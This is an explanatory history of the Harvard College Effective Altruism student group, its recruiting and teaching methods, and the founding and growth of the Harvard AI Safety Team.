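# Harvard College Effective Altruism and its path into AI safety

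## What is Harvard College Effective Altruism, and how did it change?

Harvard College Effective Altruism (HCEA) is an undergraduate group that teaches students to look for the ways to do the most good and to plan their giving and careers accordingly. Students started it in 2012, and in the early years they mostly discussed charity. In 2023 its president, Nikola Jurkovic, guessed that more people in the group worked on artificial intelligence than on other problems, according to *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (Scott and Wall-Feng, 2023), an article in the student newspaper's magazine. Nearly all the evidence for the years between comes from organisers' posts and student journalists.

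Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on it. Its best-known argument comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins a new $500 suit. Singer asks why distance should matter if giving $500 to the right charity would save a child in Africa. Ben Kuhn, who ran the Harvard group in its first years, heard this argument in high school and thought it was crazy to expect people to give away so much. In *How Philosophy Made My Life Awesome* (2013), Kuhn wrote that he came round after reading the charity evaluator GiveWell and meeting Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a couple who had lived on $11,000 in 2012 and donated $50,000.

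People in the movement compare problems by their size, by how much good a given effort does (tractability) and by how few others already work on them (neglectedness). They also consider an action's counterfactual effect, meaning how the outcome differs from what would have happened without it. One more volunteer at a well-staffed soup kitchen has a small counterfactual effect, because someone else would have served the soup.

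An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. The argument for it is that future people count as much as people alive now, that there will be far more of them unless some catastrophe intervenes, and that some of what we do today affects whether they live at all, and how well. In *Effective Altruism*, a lecture to a Harvard audience, the philosopher Will MacAskill drew the strong conclusion that anyone who wants to do the most good should concentrate on the changes that most improve the very long run. A person can agree that future people count equally and still resist his conclusion, for instance by doubting that anybody can foresee effects so far off.

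AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Alignment, one part of it, tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Longtermists care about AI safety because some of them consider AI the largest existential risk. In *The Precipice*, a book HCEA later taught, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a personal estimate of 1 in 10 for the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century, higher than for any other source.

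HCEA first called itself Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy, and people also call it Harvard Effective Altruism, HEA or Harvard EA. The Harvard University Effective Altruism Student Group, or the university-wide group for short, is a separate body that graduate students set up in 2015. There are also groups called HLS Effective Altruism, at the law school, and Harvard Graduate School of Art & Sciences Effective Altruism.

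### From one member to a board of ten, 2012–2014

An HCEA organiser wrote in the Harvard Political Review's *The New Social Movement of our Generation* in spring 2015 that the group began in 2012 with occasional meet-ups to discuss EA ideas, but Kuhn remembered being its only member at first. He would start a plan with enthusiasm, hit a problem and get discouraged. Towards the end of the first year John Sturm, who had come to some of the events, took on half of the organising and often more, and the two ran the group as co-presidents. By the time Kuhn wrote his retrospective in 2014, the group had a board of ten students, and scores more regularly came to talks.

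Enrolment seems to have jumped in autumn 2013, when Kuhn and Sturm launched a programme of talks and dinners that ended with a fundraiser. In *Semester review*, Kuhn put the rise at "something like 500%". He gave no starting figure, but he described the earlier group as a few people hanging out, so a sixfold rise would still leave a fairly small club. The same review uses the new name, "Harvard Effective Altruism (formerly Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy)". Kuhn had still used the old name in his newspaper article that October, so the group probably changed it in the last weeks of 2013.

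The group's main subject was giving. Kuhn's article is about donors, charity research and the happiness of people who give a lot. In April 2014 the group brought in the economist Eva Vivalt, whose organisation AidGrade worked out which aid programmes succeed, according to a notice on the Petrie-Flom Center's *Saturday, April 5th* page.

But the group also discussed existential risk very early on. In October 2013, while still using its philanthropic name, it hosted Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and had taken up the study of existential risk. Nir Eyal (2013), in *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn highlights X-risk*, described a crowd of undergraduates and long applause. Tallinn explained how he came to the subject, then gave what he jokingly called a sermon on the ethical duties of people who build technology. He urged them to allow for future mistakes by building in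 safety margins and questioning their own assumptions. Eyal was the group's faculty adviser, so he was sympathetic to it, but he had no obvious reason to misreport what the talk was about.

### The Future of Life Institute and Singer's visit, 2014–2015

Ales Flidr succeeded Kuhn as co-president, and under him HCEA's connection to AI risk came to include practical work. In comments on an EA forum, Flidr said he was a second-year student and that HCEA's organisers volunteered for the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn and others had founded in the Boston area in 2014 to reduce existential risks. The comments are undated, but Flidr was in the class of 2017, so his second year would have been 2014–15, around when the institute was founded. He listed the work as publicity about existential risk (articles, and Wikipedia edits to replace science fiction with science), choosing among projects,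 and conferences and panels for academics and people working in AI. He thought all of it was going much faster than expected.

Flidr came to the movement by a different route from Kuhn. He had read Singer and books on development economics, but he credited his deep interest to the *Sequences* and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, both by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to a thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead arguing that the far future is overwhelmingly important. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Ales Flidr* page, he also planned to research existential risk as a possible cause for philanthropy. So by the group's third year, one of its two leaders had been drawn to the movement largely by ideas about AI and the far future, though this doesn't tell us what ordinary members thought.

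The speakers reflected both interests. One autumn term, almost certainly in 2014, opened with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on *Superintelligence*, his book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The students' invitation appeared on the Petrie-Flom Center's *Existential Risk* page. The largest event was Singer's talk on 12 April 2015. More than 1,500 people had signed up weeks ahead, and the organisers booked a second lecture hall for the overflow. Fewer people usually attend a free talk than sign up, but The Harvard Crimson reported a packed auditorium. Singer spoke about choosing charities well and criticised the music executive David Geffen's $100 million gift to Lincoln Center in New York, saying the money would do far more good preventing or curing blindness.

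The talk opened Harvard's first Effective Altruism Week, which ran to 17 April, with the Philosophy Department as co-sponsor. The organisers wrote in a planning post, *EA Week at Harvard*, that their first aim was to reach as many students and faculty as possible. They also sought about $10,000 for effective charities, since Singer typically asked this of his hosts. The week included a talk by the economist Daron Acemoglu on why some countries are poor, a panel on earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary), a film screening on existential risk, and a competition for coaching from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

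HCEA's programme in 2015 was mainly about poverty and giving, with some career advice. But the organiser's article for the Harvard Political Review, published in the same month as Singer's visit, made the longtermist argument. It lists "unfriendly" AI first among the existential risks, spends a long paragraph on the scientists and technologists who had recently taken up the subject, and concludes that a catastrophe that wiped out humankind would make present work against hunger and disease "practically futile in comparison". The article is also openly promotional, and its claim that the Harvard conversation had "long moved past" whether EA was valid is hard to believe. That December, GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld spoke on where to donate, to an audience that The Harvard Crimson (2015) described as small.

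Meanwhile, the university-wide group had started. One of its co-founders explained in *PAF off to a good start* (2016) that it recruited graduate students into teams that gave wealthy donors and foundations free advice on where their money would do the most good. It had eight student fellows in autumn 2015 and fifteen the following spring, working on subjects like sanitation and mental health in Africa.

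### A plan to find a few committed people, 2018–19

The clearest statement of a change of aim comes from this second group's president, Cullen O'Keefe (2018), who posted the plan *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19* in August 2018. He observed that the leading EA organisations had money but lacked people. In a survey by 80,000 Hours, they had rated their shortage of funds at 1.3 on a scale up to 4, and had said they would need $250,000 to give up their most recent junior hire for three years. If one junior recruit is worth that much, a student fundraiser can hardly do as much good as persuading one able student to change career. O'Keefe concluded that the group's resources would "virtually always" do the most good when spent on career changes.

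O'Keefe therefore wanted the group to concentrate on what he called Core EAs, roughly people who give EA considerations at least 80% of the weight when choosing a career. It would prompt students to consider such a life, deepen their commitment and keep them from drifting away. He wanted to scale back campaigns asking people to pledge part of their income, but not drop them, partly because a sudden break would hurt relations with organisations that had supported the group, and partly because he had come to EA through pledge work on global poverty.

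O'Keefe used a "funnel" model from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that supports local and university groups. Students first learn just enough about EA to tell whether it interests them. O'Keefe thought the usual introductory lecture did this poorly, because it covers too many topics to explain any of them in depth and overwhelms newcomers. Interested students then meet one-on-one with an organiser, who can explain the ideas more carefully and start a friendship. The meeting also filters lightly for reliability, since students have to sign up and show up. The few who become committed mostly teach themselves by then, and need career advice, introductions and company. O'Keefe quoted CEA's rule that getting a few people through every stage matters more than moving everyone along one stage. He admitted that he had no solid model of the last stage.

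The plan was also openly longtermist. CEA believed that the best opportunities to do good lay in helping the long-term future, and O'Keefe wrote that the group "should mirror this" without pushing short-term causes aside. Some of his readers worried about cause neutrality, the principle that the movement should not favour any problem in advance. He answered that neutrality means choosing impartially, which still allows a group to reach a conclusion. He also described longtermism as a way of framing questions that shifted the balance among causes without ruling any out. The argument has some merit, but a student group that adopts a national charity's conclusion has not done the impartial comparing itself. He also proposed putting less emphasis on longtermism and other specialised ideas in early outreach to newcomers.

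Holly Elmore, who commented on O'Keefe's drafts, wrote that she was torn between his approach and spreading the word through Harvard. She thought wide outreach would raise EA's standing among influential people, get students used to the idea of giving more than they had considered, and also turn up more potential core members. O'Keefe's version seemed to her "to make EA into a secret society", which made her uncomfortable, though she was open to it. She thought both the university-wide group and HCEA had been strongest when they did a lot in public while working hard behind the scenes on their core organisers. Public work had given those organisers something more immediately altruistic to do than planning their own careers.

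O'Keefe printed Elmore's objection in a footnote and largely agreed with it. He replied that public activity still had value and direct work was good for morale, but he thought developing Core EAs was worth more. This answers her point about value but does not address her unease about what kind of organisation a group becomes when it mainly selects people. She also asked whether the group would be just a feeder for EA organisations. He said no, because a Core EA could follow an unorthodox path and a student group knew its members well enough to help with one.

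O'Keefe states in the first footnote that the plan covers every Harvard school except Harvard College, so it cannot show what HCEA decided or did. The two groups did share people and ideas. O'Keefe relied heavily on advice that Flidr, by then a former HCEA co-president, had written with James Aung of the Oxford group, and Elmore spoke of both Harvard groups together. HCEA's organisers therefore probably knew this way of thinking, but evidence that they adopted it would have to come from the College group itself.

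### HCEA since 2020

The direct evidence supports the same conclusion. At some point after Ord's book came out in 2020, Harvard EA's undergraduates were offering *The Precipice Fellowship*, a seven-week course on existential risk, alongside their general introduction, the Arete Fellowship. In 2023 Daniela Shuman, who helped run Arete, told Scott and Wall-Feng that the group focused mainly on "getting high-potential individuals into careers" where they could work on the problems EA ranks highest. Jurkovic gave a practical reason for the move away from donations: college students do not have much money.

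On its website, the group calls itself Harvard EA and gives a different account of its history. It describes a "theory of change" that leads from introductory courses, through research and career advice, to EA careers after graduation, and dates it to 2014. This is hard to reconcile with the fundraisers and giving talks of 2014 and 2015, unless the organisers already saw those events as a way to recruit. The group seems to have attributed a later aim to its early years.

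Figures for the group's size are mostly guesses. Jurkovic estimated that "between 20 and 50" students took part in regular programming in 2023, with dozens more in the introductory courses and hundreds on the mailing lists. Kuhn had reported a mailing list of a few hundred students in 2014. These figures are too rough to compare closely, but they give no sign that the group was ever a mass movement, despite the crowd Singer drew.

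Students had founded a separate group for AI, the Harvard AI Safety Team, in 2022. An undated notice for Harvard EA's *Intro to EA + Open House* announced a joint September event with that team and the Harvard-MIT Project on Existential Risk. HCEA had no AI safety programme of its own when Scott and Wall-Feng wrote about it in 2023, although one of its board members recalled that it was interested in little besides AI and longtermism.

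The group was still active in autumn 2025, when it advertised seven weekly two-hour Arete sessions starting on 29 September, in sections of five to eight students. According to its site, applications open in January for the spring round and in September for the autumn round. The site also describes an eight-week research programme for Harvard and MIT students, covering AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare. So some AI safety work now takes place under the group's own name. The site gives no membership figure. The group's survival was not guaranteed. The University of Pennsylvania had an active chapter in 2015, but 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the club there as revived.

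The name has changed again. The site now mostly uses HUEA, short for "Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism" on Harvard EA's *Board of Advisors* page, which lists the psychologist Joshua Greene as faculty adviser. In 2018, Elmore had used the same abbreviation for the university-wide group. The courses are open to students from every Harvard school, so the undergraduate and university-wide groups are less distinct than they were when O'Keefe left the College out of his plan.

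## How did the group recruit and teach, and what did its organisers learn?

Kuhn and Sturm called the talks and dinners they launched in autumn 2013 a "philanthropy fellowship", and HCEA still calls its main course a fellowship. They found most of their speakers by emailing strangers. Kuhn estimated that about 20% of these strangers gave a talk, some only after a second email, and he admitted that the Harvard name helped. An anonymous donor agreed to match whatever the students raised. The organisers advertised the fellowship on many mailing lists and at all their events at the start of the year, when Singer and Tallinn were apparently already on the programme.

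Students filled in a short application. The organisers then interviewed suitable applicants individually, mostly to get to know them and to explain the schedule and expected attendance. Anyone could come to the talks, but only fellows had dinner with the speakers. Each term ended with a joint project. In the autumn the fellows raised money for GiveWell's three top charities, and in the spring they ran an experiment on recruitment.

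The fellowship gave the group a core of regulars. Kuhn thought the dinners were a big incentive, and that the application made membership seem hard to get and therefore worth having, although the organisers rejected only a couple of people, mainly to keep out anyone who just wanted to promote their own charity. He also thought that students who promised at the start of term to attend everything would give it priority once their coursework piled up. He warned that he had verified none of these explanations. Admission had become more competitive by spring 2015, when 67 students applied for 24 places, as HCEA's organiser reported in the Harvard Political Review.

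The theory about early promises looks the weakest. In *Thoughts on outreach*, Kuhn reported "substantial attrition" at the weekly meetings in both terms, despite the organisers' best efforts, and said they had essentially lost touch with many of the autumn fellows after the programme ended. His two accounts are compatible, since a small core could have stayed while many others left, but he gave no numbers for either group. He thought more fellows would have stayed if they'd had something to do, but it was hard to find activities that fitted into a student's week, plausibly did some good, and looked like a sensible use of time to a casual observer.

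Kuhn recalled that fifteen or twenty people at the dinners would drift into one conversation where almost nobody talked, probably because they were nervous about speaking in front of so many near-strangers. His solution was to split into smaller groups.

### Finding people who were already interested

HCEA first tried to publicise itself with a table at the student activities fair. Three hours there brought in one person who came to more than one meeting. Kuhn blamed himself because he felt that the idea of working out the best way to improve the world sounded crazy, and he let it show. He later did much better with what HCEA called a giving game, in which he walked up to students in a dining hall, held out a dollar bill and asked which charity should have it.

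Kuhn had hoped that the group would grow by word of mouth, but enthusiasm faded each time it was passed on. Pressing his friends to come mostly failed too, though several became interested after he stopped. Singer overflowed a 350-seat room when he visited a year or so before the 2015 talk, but most of the audience seemed to have no interest in the group's other activities. A booth at an activities fair turned up two of the most dedicated members, both of whom later joined the board. Kuhn guessed that the best methods worked by finding people with a "latent interest" in effective altruism, and he doubted that trying to create interest where there was none was much use. This account rests on one organiser's memory of a few recruits, but it is more believable because he reported his failures as well as his successes.

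The fellows' experiment in spring 2014 gives harder evidence on a narrower question, namely which charities to show to newcomers. According to Harvard College Effective Altruism's *HEA's Spring 2014 research* (2014), the fellows stood at the exit of Annenberg dining hall, where most of the diners were first-years, and gave each willing student a dollar to donate. The student chose among three charities on a laptop, which displayed one of three sets at random:

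- The control set had three global health and poverty charities (the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and GiveDirectly), with a few bullet points on each.
- The "effectiveness" set had the same charities with an extra bullet point on cost-effectiveness, for example that deworming medicine costs $0.73–0.99 per child.
- The "speculative" set kept the malaria charity but replaced the other two with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on existential risk from AI, and 80,000 Hours, a "meta" charity, meaning one that tries to get more people doing good effectively.

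An HCEA member then asked the student to explain the choice and briefly described the group. The member also offered to add the student to the mailing lists of HCEA and The Life You Can Save, an organisation that promotes giving to effective charities.

| Charities shown | Students | Joined HCEA's list | Joined The Life You Can Save's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 58 | 36 (62.1%) | 21 (36.2%) |
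| Effectiveness | 59 | 28 (47.5%) | 16 (27.1%) |
| Speculative | 62 | 26 (41.9%) | 13 (21.0%) |

Students who saw the speculative set were about two-thirds as likely to join HCEA's list as students in the control group (relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.47–0.96, p = 0.03). The interval ranges from about a halving of sign-ups to almost no change. This was the only one of the fellows' four such comparisons to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. Because the fellows swapped two charities at once, nobody can tell whether the AI charity or the careers charity put people off. The group also admitted that its test of the cost-effectiveness information was flawed, because the longer text may simply have bored people.

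The experiment is decent but not strong evidence that existential risk and movement-building made a worse first impression on Harvard first-years than malaria and deworming did. It can't show which set was better at finding future members. Kuhn noted that few people from the giving games got further involved, and if he was right about latent interest, the 26 who signed up after seeing the speculative set might have been the keener ones. The group said only that it would keep the results in mind for its next giving games. O'Keefe's 2018 plan advised playing down longtermism with newcomers, which fits the finding.

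### "Don't teach, signpost"

In 2018, Flidr and James Aung of the Oxford group published the advice that O'Keefe drew on, which would have ruled out much of this programme. They told organisers to "default to 1:1's" by contacting members and inviting them for a coffee or a walk. Organisers could then use these conversations as a benchmark for other projects. A project that takes seven hours should do at least as much good as seven one-on-one conversations, other things equal. They also advised against trying to teach effective altruism at all, since good articles, talks and podcasts already explained it better than a student could. Organisers should instead direct people to this material, for example by sending someone three links relevant to their interests after a conversation.

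They saw outreach as an offer that people could accept or decline. Aung, as quoted by O'Keefe, judged an event by whether someone in the audience would afterwards know if effective altruism was an idea they'd be interested in. Many of Oxford's speaker events had failed that test, and so had its fundraising campaign. Kuhn, whose fellowship consisted largely of speaker events and a fundraiser, might have answered that they were still useful because they lent the group credibility and gave its core members something to organise.

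Flidr and Aung said that most of their rules came from anecdotes rather than systematic data, and they did not want groups to cut all their larger activities. The seven-hour rule measures the organiser's time, so it only helps someone who already has a good idea of what one conversation achieves. But it does prompt organisers to consider what else they could have done with an afternoon, which they tend to overlook when their calendar is full of events.

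Other organisers disagreed in the comments on *Heuristics from Running Harvard and Oxford EA Groups*. A former co-president of the Cambridge group in England described a formal committee of more than 40 people that had run around eight events a week, plus about four for existing members. Perhaps a fifth or a tenth of the committee became deeply committed, but its size gave newcomers many more chances to come across the group. An Oxford organiser, replying to a different reader, had criticised the Cambridge model because committee posts select for people willing to do menial tasks for the prestige, and because the keenest members then spend time on administration when they could be learning. Another commenter thought the value of persuasion depended on several things, including the quality of the recruits it brings in, how many more people the movement needs, and how many people would like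 effective altruism only if somebody presented it well. If there are many such people, persuasion is worth a lot, and a group that only makes offers will miss them.

The Oxford organiser also took the advice as an argument against introductory discussion groups, because people can often learn the basics from a borrowed book. That same summer, HCEA centred its recruitment on an introductory discussion group.

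### The Arete Fellowship

The group had run a fellowship in some form since its early days, but by spring 2018 nobody was really in charge of it and the materials were in disarray. That summer the board appointed an undergraduate, Stephen Casper, as fellowship chair. Casper archived the old materials, wrote new ones from scratch, and renamed the fellowship Arete, a Greek word for excellence or virtue. He designed the materials for other groups to copy, and included a detailed handover document so that the fellowship would not depend on any one organiser.

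The course lasted nine weeks. Each week the fellows did about an hour of reading, filled in a short online form and met for an hour's discussion over dinner. The course also included social events, one-on-one conversations, a giving game and a blog post by each fellow. Discussion leaders needed only general familiarity with effective altruism and willingness to learn the curriculum. The design partly resembles what Flidr and Aung recommended, since fellows learned the ideas mainly from readings and still had one-on-one conversations. But everyone covered the same ideas in the same order, whereas Flidr and Aung had told organisers not to worry about the order.

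In the first year, 2018–19, 43 of 45 fellows completed the course, and Casper wrote that about half remained involved in the club "with varying degrees of activity". Many of the spring applicants had heard about it from friends who took it in the autumn. He called the fellowship the club's main source of new members. There is little reason to doubt the completion figure, which is a simple count, but Casper had reason to present the programme well because he had just finished running it and was encouraging other groups to adopt it.

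Another organiser, a student at Tufts University, gave a much lower figure in November 2022, writing that only 2–10% of students who start a course of this kind engage with effective altruism afterwards. When a reader asked for the source, the organiser cited conversations with people running the Stanford and Harvard groups. The organiser added that the answer depended on whom you asked and how they defined retention, and that 10% was the number that came up most.

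The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. Casper counted anyone still active in the club to any degree, at most a few months after the course ended, and perhaps only weeks after for the spring fellows. The Tufts organiser's sources may well have meant people still seriously engaged much later. Half of 45 is about 22 people and a tenth is four or five. Plausibly, 22 students still came to something in 2019, and four or five went on to make effective altruism a large part of their lives. The Cambridge guess for committee members, a tenth to a fifth, is close to the lower figure. The figures also come from different years and partly from different universities, and the lower one is hearsay from someone arguing for an alternative. Neither shows how many people stayed because of the course, since some of them would have found the group anyway.

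The format clearly spread. By the time Casper wrote, MIT, Duke, Stanford, Houston, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Minerva had adopted it, and at least seven more colleges planned to start that autumn. Effective Altruism Duke's *Arete Fellowship Fall 2021* (2021) advertised a programme "now offered at dozens of universities across the world", and Columbia EA (2025) was still recruiting for an eight-week course called Arete four years later. This popularity is poor evidence of results, since a new group could download the whole course for free. An organiser at the University of Pennsylvania called this ease an "accidental upside" in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, a post from 2021 or earlier.

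At Harvard the course grew and got shorter. Shuman told Scott and Wall-Feng that it had, at a guess, about 40 fellows in autumn 2022 alone, nearly as many as in the whole of Casper's year. By then it ran for seven weeks. By autumn 2025, according to Harvard College Effective Altruism, fellows spent about half of each two-hour meeting reading the assigned articles and most of the rest discussing them. One or two leaders ask questions, but the participants do most of the talking. A fellow now spends about 14 hours on the weekly sessions and readings, compared with roughly 18 in 2018. Reading during the meeting ensures that everyone has read the text before the discussion starts, but it leaves them no time to think it over first.

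### The argument for retreats

The Pennsylvania organiser thought that weekly courses suited the most enthusiastic students badly. *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* says that excited newcomers must wait a week for the next hour of discussion, and by then schoolwork has made everyone forget the last one. It also argues that the busiest people are the least likely to commit to eight weeks, and that an hour is too short for the kind of late-night conversation in which people rethink their lives. The post also gives a good argument for the slower format, which is that weeks of reflection let people test the arguments and talk to others before a big decision. It adds that the organiser's own parents would be upset by a change of career after a three-day retreat.

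In April 2022 Trevor Levin, a former co-president of Harvard EA who posts as tlevin, argued that retreats should be a top priority for university groups, and maybe the top one. At conferences he kept hearing about people who had accepted the reasoning about which problems matter most but carried on with their previous plans until a weekend retreat made them feel they should act on it. He thought this was partly because students are used to discussing ideas in classrooms without acting on them, and most of a group's programme takes place in something like a classroom. He also thought high-achieving students choose careers largely by their sense of who they are. He had seen himself as a public policy generalist, and had to feel safe giving that up before he could ask what work would do the most good.

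A retreat was meant to help by giving people time to reflect, plenty of one-on-one conversation and new friends who took the ideas seriously. Levin recommended going away for at least one night, preferably two, early in the term, with long walks and unstructured time. He wanted newcomers to make up less than half of those attending. *A model for engagement growth in universities*, a December 2021 post on which he had given feedback, suggested 10–30%. Its author, who had co-founded a group in Croatia before joining the community around Harvard and MIT, believed that people grow more committed mainly by spending time with people who are already committed. In autumn 2021, some highly engaged visitors from Stanford and Brown had spent a lot of time with a few promising students there, including the author, and some of those students had since become highly engaged.

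If people pick up commitment from those around them, as that theory holds, they may change their plans at a retreat because of the company, so such changes are weak evidence that the arguments are good. The post warns that too many newcomers might cluster together and amplify unsound objections, but limiting their numbers would presumably suppress some sound objections too. A commenter worried that inviting a chosen few to mix with the most engaged people would create a "cool kids club" and make everyone else feel unwelcome.

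Harvard EA's own retreat that spring was fairly relaxed. Fifty people registered and about 32 came. They played board games on Friday evening. Saturday began with an opening session and hikes, and in each of three afternoon slots people could take a one-on-one walk or join a workshop. One workshop covered forecasting. Another, on AI policy, was the only one about a particular cause and the only one to run twice. The evening had "Hamming circles", small groups where people take turns talking through an important problem in their lives, followed by a hot tub and a fire pit. Sunday had more walks, a careers session and a closing session. Levin estimated that planning took roughly 10 to 12 hours, compared with about 35 for a policy retreat he had run in Washington, because the retreat centre supplied the meals and the organisers already had workshops prepared.

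When a reader asked how many people had changed their plans, Levin guessed, without much confidence, that the median person probably became slightly more interested. He thought 5–10% might make a major shift, such as from seeing effective altruism as a useful way to think about climate policy to being gripped by existential risk. That would be two or three people at a retreat of 32. Retreats had also shifted his own priorities from biosecurity towards AI policy or building up the movement. The reader said that retreats and conferences had brought them many connections but had not greatly changed their motivation or ambition.

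The stories that persuaded Levin came mostly from people he met at effective altruism conferences, where someone put off by a retreat would be unlikely to go. The Tufts organiser tried a small comparison in autumn 2022, running a four-day retreat in Maine for eight students, five of them beginners. It felt far more intense than any course, and several participants soon came back for more. But the feedback scores were much like those from ordinary courses, and the organiser pointed out that people who agree to such a weekend differ from those who join a discussion group. For a broader study, *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*, an intern at CEA used surveys, budgets and conversations with people from 15 retreats. The intern allowed that a few attendees might benefit far more than the ones the project had come across. That possibility matters because Levin's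 case depends on rare, large changes, which a satisfaction survey is likely to miss.

In August 2023 Levin added a note saying that he basically no longer endorsed the post as written, though he left a lightly edited version up. He now thought that university groups should mainly help people learn a lot and become excellent at things the world needs, mostly by providing welcoming places on campus to work and talk together. He based this view partly on what he believed had made the Harvard AI Safety Team successful, and partly on a critique of university groups that had singled out retreats. He also now considered retreats more costly than he'd realised. He thought organisers who still wanted to run one should design it for a particular audience, such as early-career people interested in AI policy who want to meet those already working on it in Washington, and that "workshop" would be a better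 word for such an event.

He still believed that some groups should consider retreats, depending on their needs and how many organisers they had. His reasons for changing his mind were about the purpose of a student group and the resources a weekend retreat takes. He gave no new evidence on how often people change their plans, so the 5–10% figure from 2022 is still a guess.

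## How did the Harvard AI Safety Team begin, and who went into AI safety work?

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) began in spring 2022 as a weekly reading dinner. According to Scott and Wall-Feng, its founders were Xander Davies, of the class of 2023, and Fiona Pollack, of the class of 2025, who had a grant at the time to organise Harvard's effective altruism community. Davies told The Harvard Crimson in March 2023 that after he began machine learning research, he came across arguments that increasingly powerful AI systems might seriously endanger humanity. He wanted to create the community of safety researchers that he had lacked.

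Before the Harvard AI Safety Team began, organisers spent a term on outreach about existential risk, handing out copies of *The Precipice*, running reading groups and holding weekly dinners. The founders gave this outreach much of the credit for what followed, because it left them with interested people to invite. They individually emailed and followed up with everyone they knew to be interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. This fits Kuhn's earlier guess about latent interest.

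To join, a student had to be considering a career in alignment. The founders advised groups at other universities to set a similar bar, even if it left them with about five people. After three months the team had more than 15 active members. Nearly all of them were seriously considering careers in AI safety, which is unsurprising because the team had more or less required it.

Meetings ran from 5:30 to 7:30 on Mondays, with dinner. Members had no homework. They spent about half the time reading in silence, often on paper, and then discussed what they had read. In the first term they covered overviews of alignment, research on the inner workings of language models, and the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Guest researchers sometimes spoke, which the founders valued mainly because it showed newer members that people did this work for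 a living. Before most meetings Davies contacted the members who seemed least likely to come. He also took care with the food, the slides and the room.

This format needs leaders who know the field, because somebody has to pick good papers every week. HCEA's Arete course later used the same format, and its organisers may have got the idea from the team.

### Why they wanted a separate group

Harvard already had groups doing outreach on effective altruism and existential risk. The founders thought that a group only for AI safety would have a clearer purpose and could include people with other motives. They wanted students to find alignment interesting as well as important, so they focused the website and meetings on research and kept general talk of existential risk to a minimum. Doing research would also give members skills and credibility for jobs. They also thought morale would be better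 if members felt they were working on a frightening problem rather than just talking about it.

The founders conceded that the plan could backfire. Some students they introduced to AI might later do research that led to harmful systems. The group might also hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can), which they considered a serious risk. They also worried that making the subject prominent at Harvard could have unexpected effects. Their main safeguard was to aim technical training at students who had already taken an introductory course, where they would have discussed the dangers.

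This is a fairly weak safeguard. Someone can take a ten-week course on the risks of AI and still take a job making it more capable, and pitching AI safety as a set of interesting technical problems will attract some people who mostly like the problems. The organisers also seem to have relaxed the condition quickly. When they advertised a machine learning bootcamp for January 2023, they invited students with an interest in AI safety and little experience, and didn't mention a prior course.

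### The expansion of autumn 2022

Over the next term the team grew quickly, together with its sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). Near the end of 2022, Davies and other organisers described the term in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. More than 230 people applied for an introductory course, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60, including undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs, were still attending when the organisers wrote.

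The organisers advertised the course on the mailing lists and websites of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They adapted it from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a seven-week curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo, and extended it to ten weeks so that people could do all the reading in the meetings. If a reading went badly in the sections that met early in the week, the organisers tried to find a clearer one before the other sections met.

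All but one of the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic, and most were doctoral students. HCEA had asked much less of its Arete leaders. More than a dozen organisers worked over ten hours a week, and several worked more or less full-time.

Even so, fewer than half of the people who enrolled in the introductory course were still coming by the end. Almost everyone had finished Arete in its first year, but Arete was much smaller and did not ask anyone to follow machine learning papers. A smaller programme on AI governance, meaning the laws and policies that control how AI is built and used, kept 14 of its 15 participants that same autumn.

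The organisers said that dropout was much worse at MIT and suggested several reasons: MAIA had no office, started later in the term, had fewer friends joining together, and MIT students might dislike reading groups. HAIST had opened an office near campus, where it held almost all its meetings and where members worked and socialised, while MAIA's meetings moved between classrooms. The comparison suggests that an office helps, but the organisers could not separate its effect from that of the other differences.

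They also thought they had left the technical material too late. Many participants said their favourite part of the course was recent work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left. Only those who stayed could name it as a favourite, so it is unclear whether teaching it earlier would have kept the others.

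An organiser of a similar group at the University of Southern California replied that students there had also seemed to prefer technical material, particularly coding assignments. But many members still did not believe that AI posed an existential risk, and the organiser planned to add more discussion of it. If Harvard's pitch also left members unconvinced of the risk, the safeguard against training people for the wrong work would be even weaker.

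The organisers regretted that introductory teaching had dominated the term. They had meant to spend more time on engineering skills and research, and had little to offer their experienced members. A programme that paired 20 students with research mentors did not start until late October, so most of the students did little research. One organiser guessed that there were six to ten projects, each with one to three students who had almost no previous research experience. This organiser saw training as the main benefit, and had warned students when pitching some of the projects that the work probably would not help with alignment.

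Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran two retreats that term for 85 people in all, including guests from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, and from the safety research group Redwood Research. The organisers considered the retreats unusually effective because "multiple participants" at each said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. The organisers didn't say how many, and people often say such things just after a retreat they enjoyed.

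### The team under its new name

The Harvard Crimson reported that by March 2023 HAIST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship. Members were working on ways to detect anomalous behaviour in AI systems and to find which internal components produce a given behaviour. Within a year the group had renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) reported that it had about 60 undergraduate and graduate students and an office on the corner of Church and Brattle Streets. The university had not yet officially recognised it. Gabriel Wu, the group's director, said that no Harvard class approached AI safety the way the group did.

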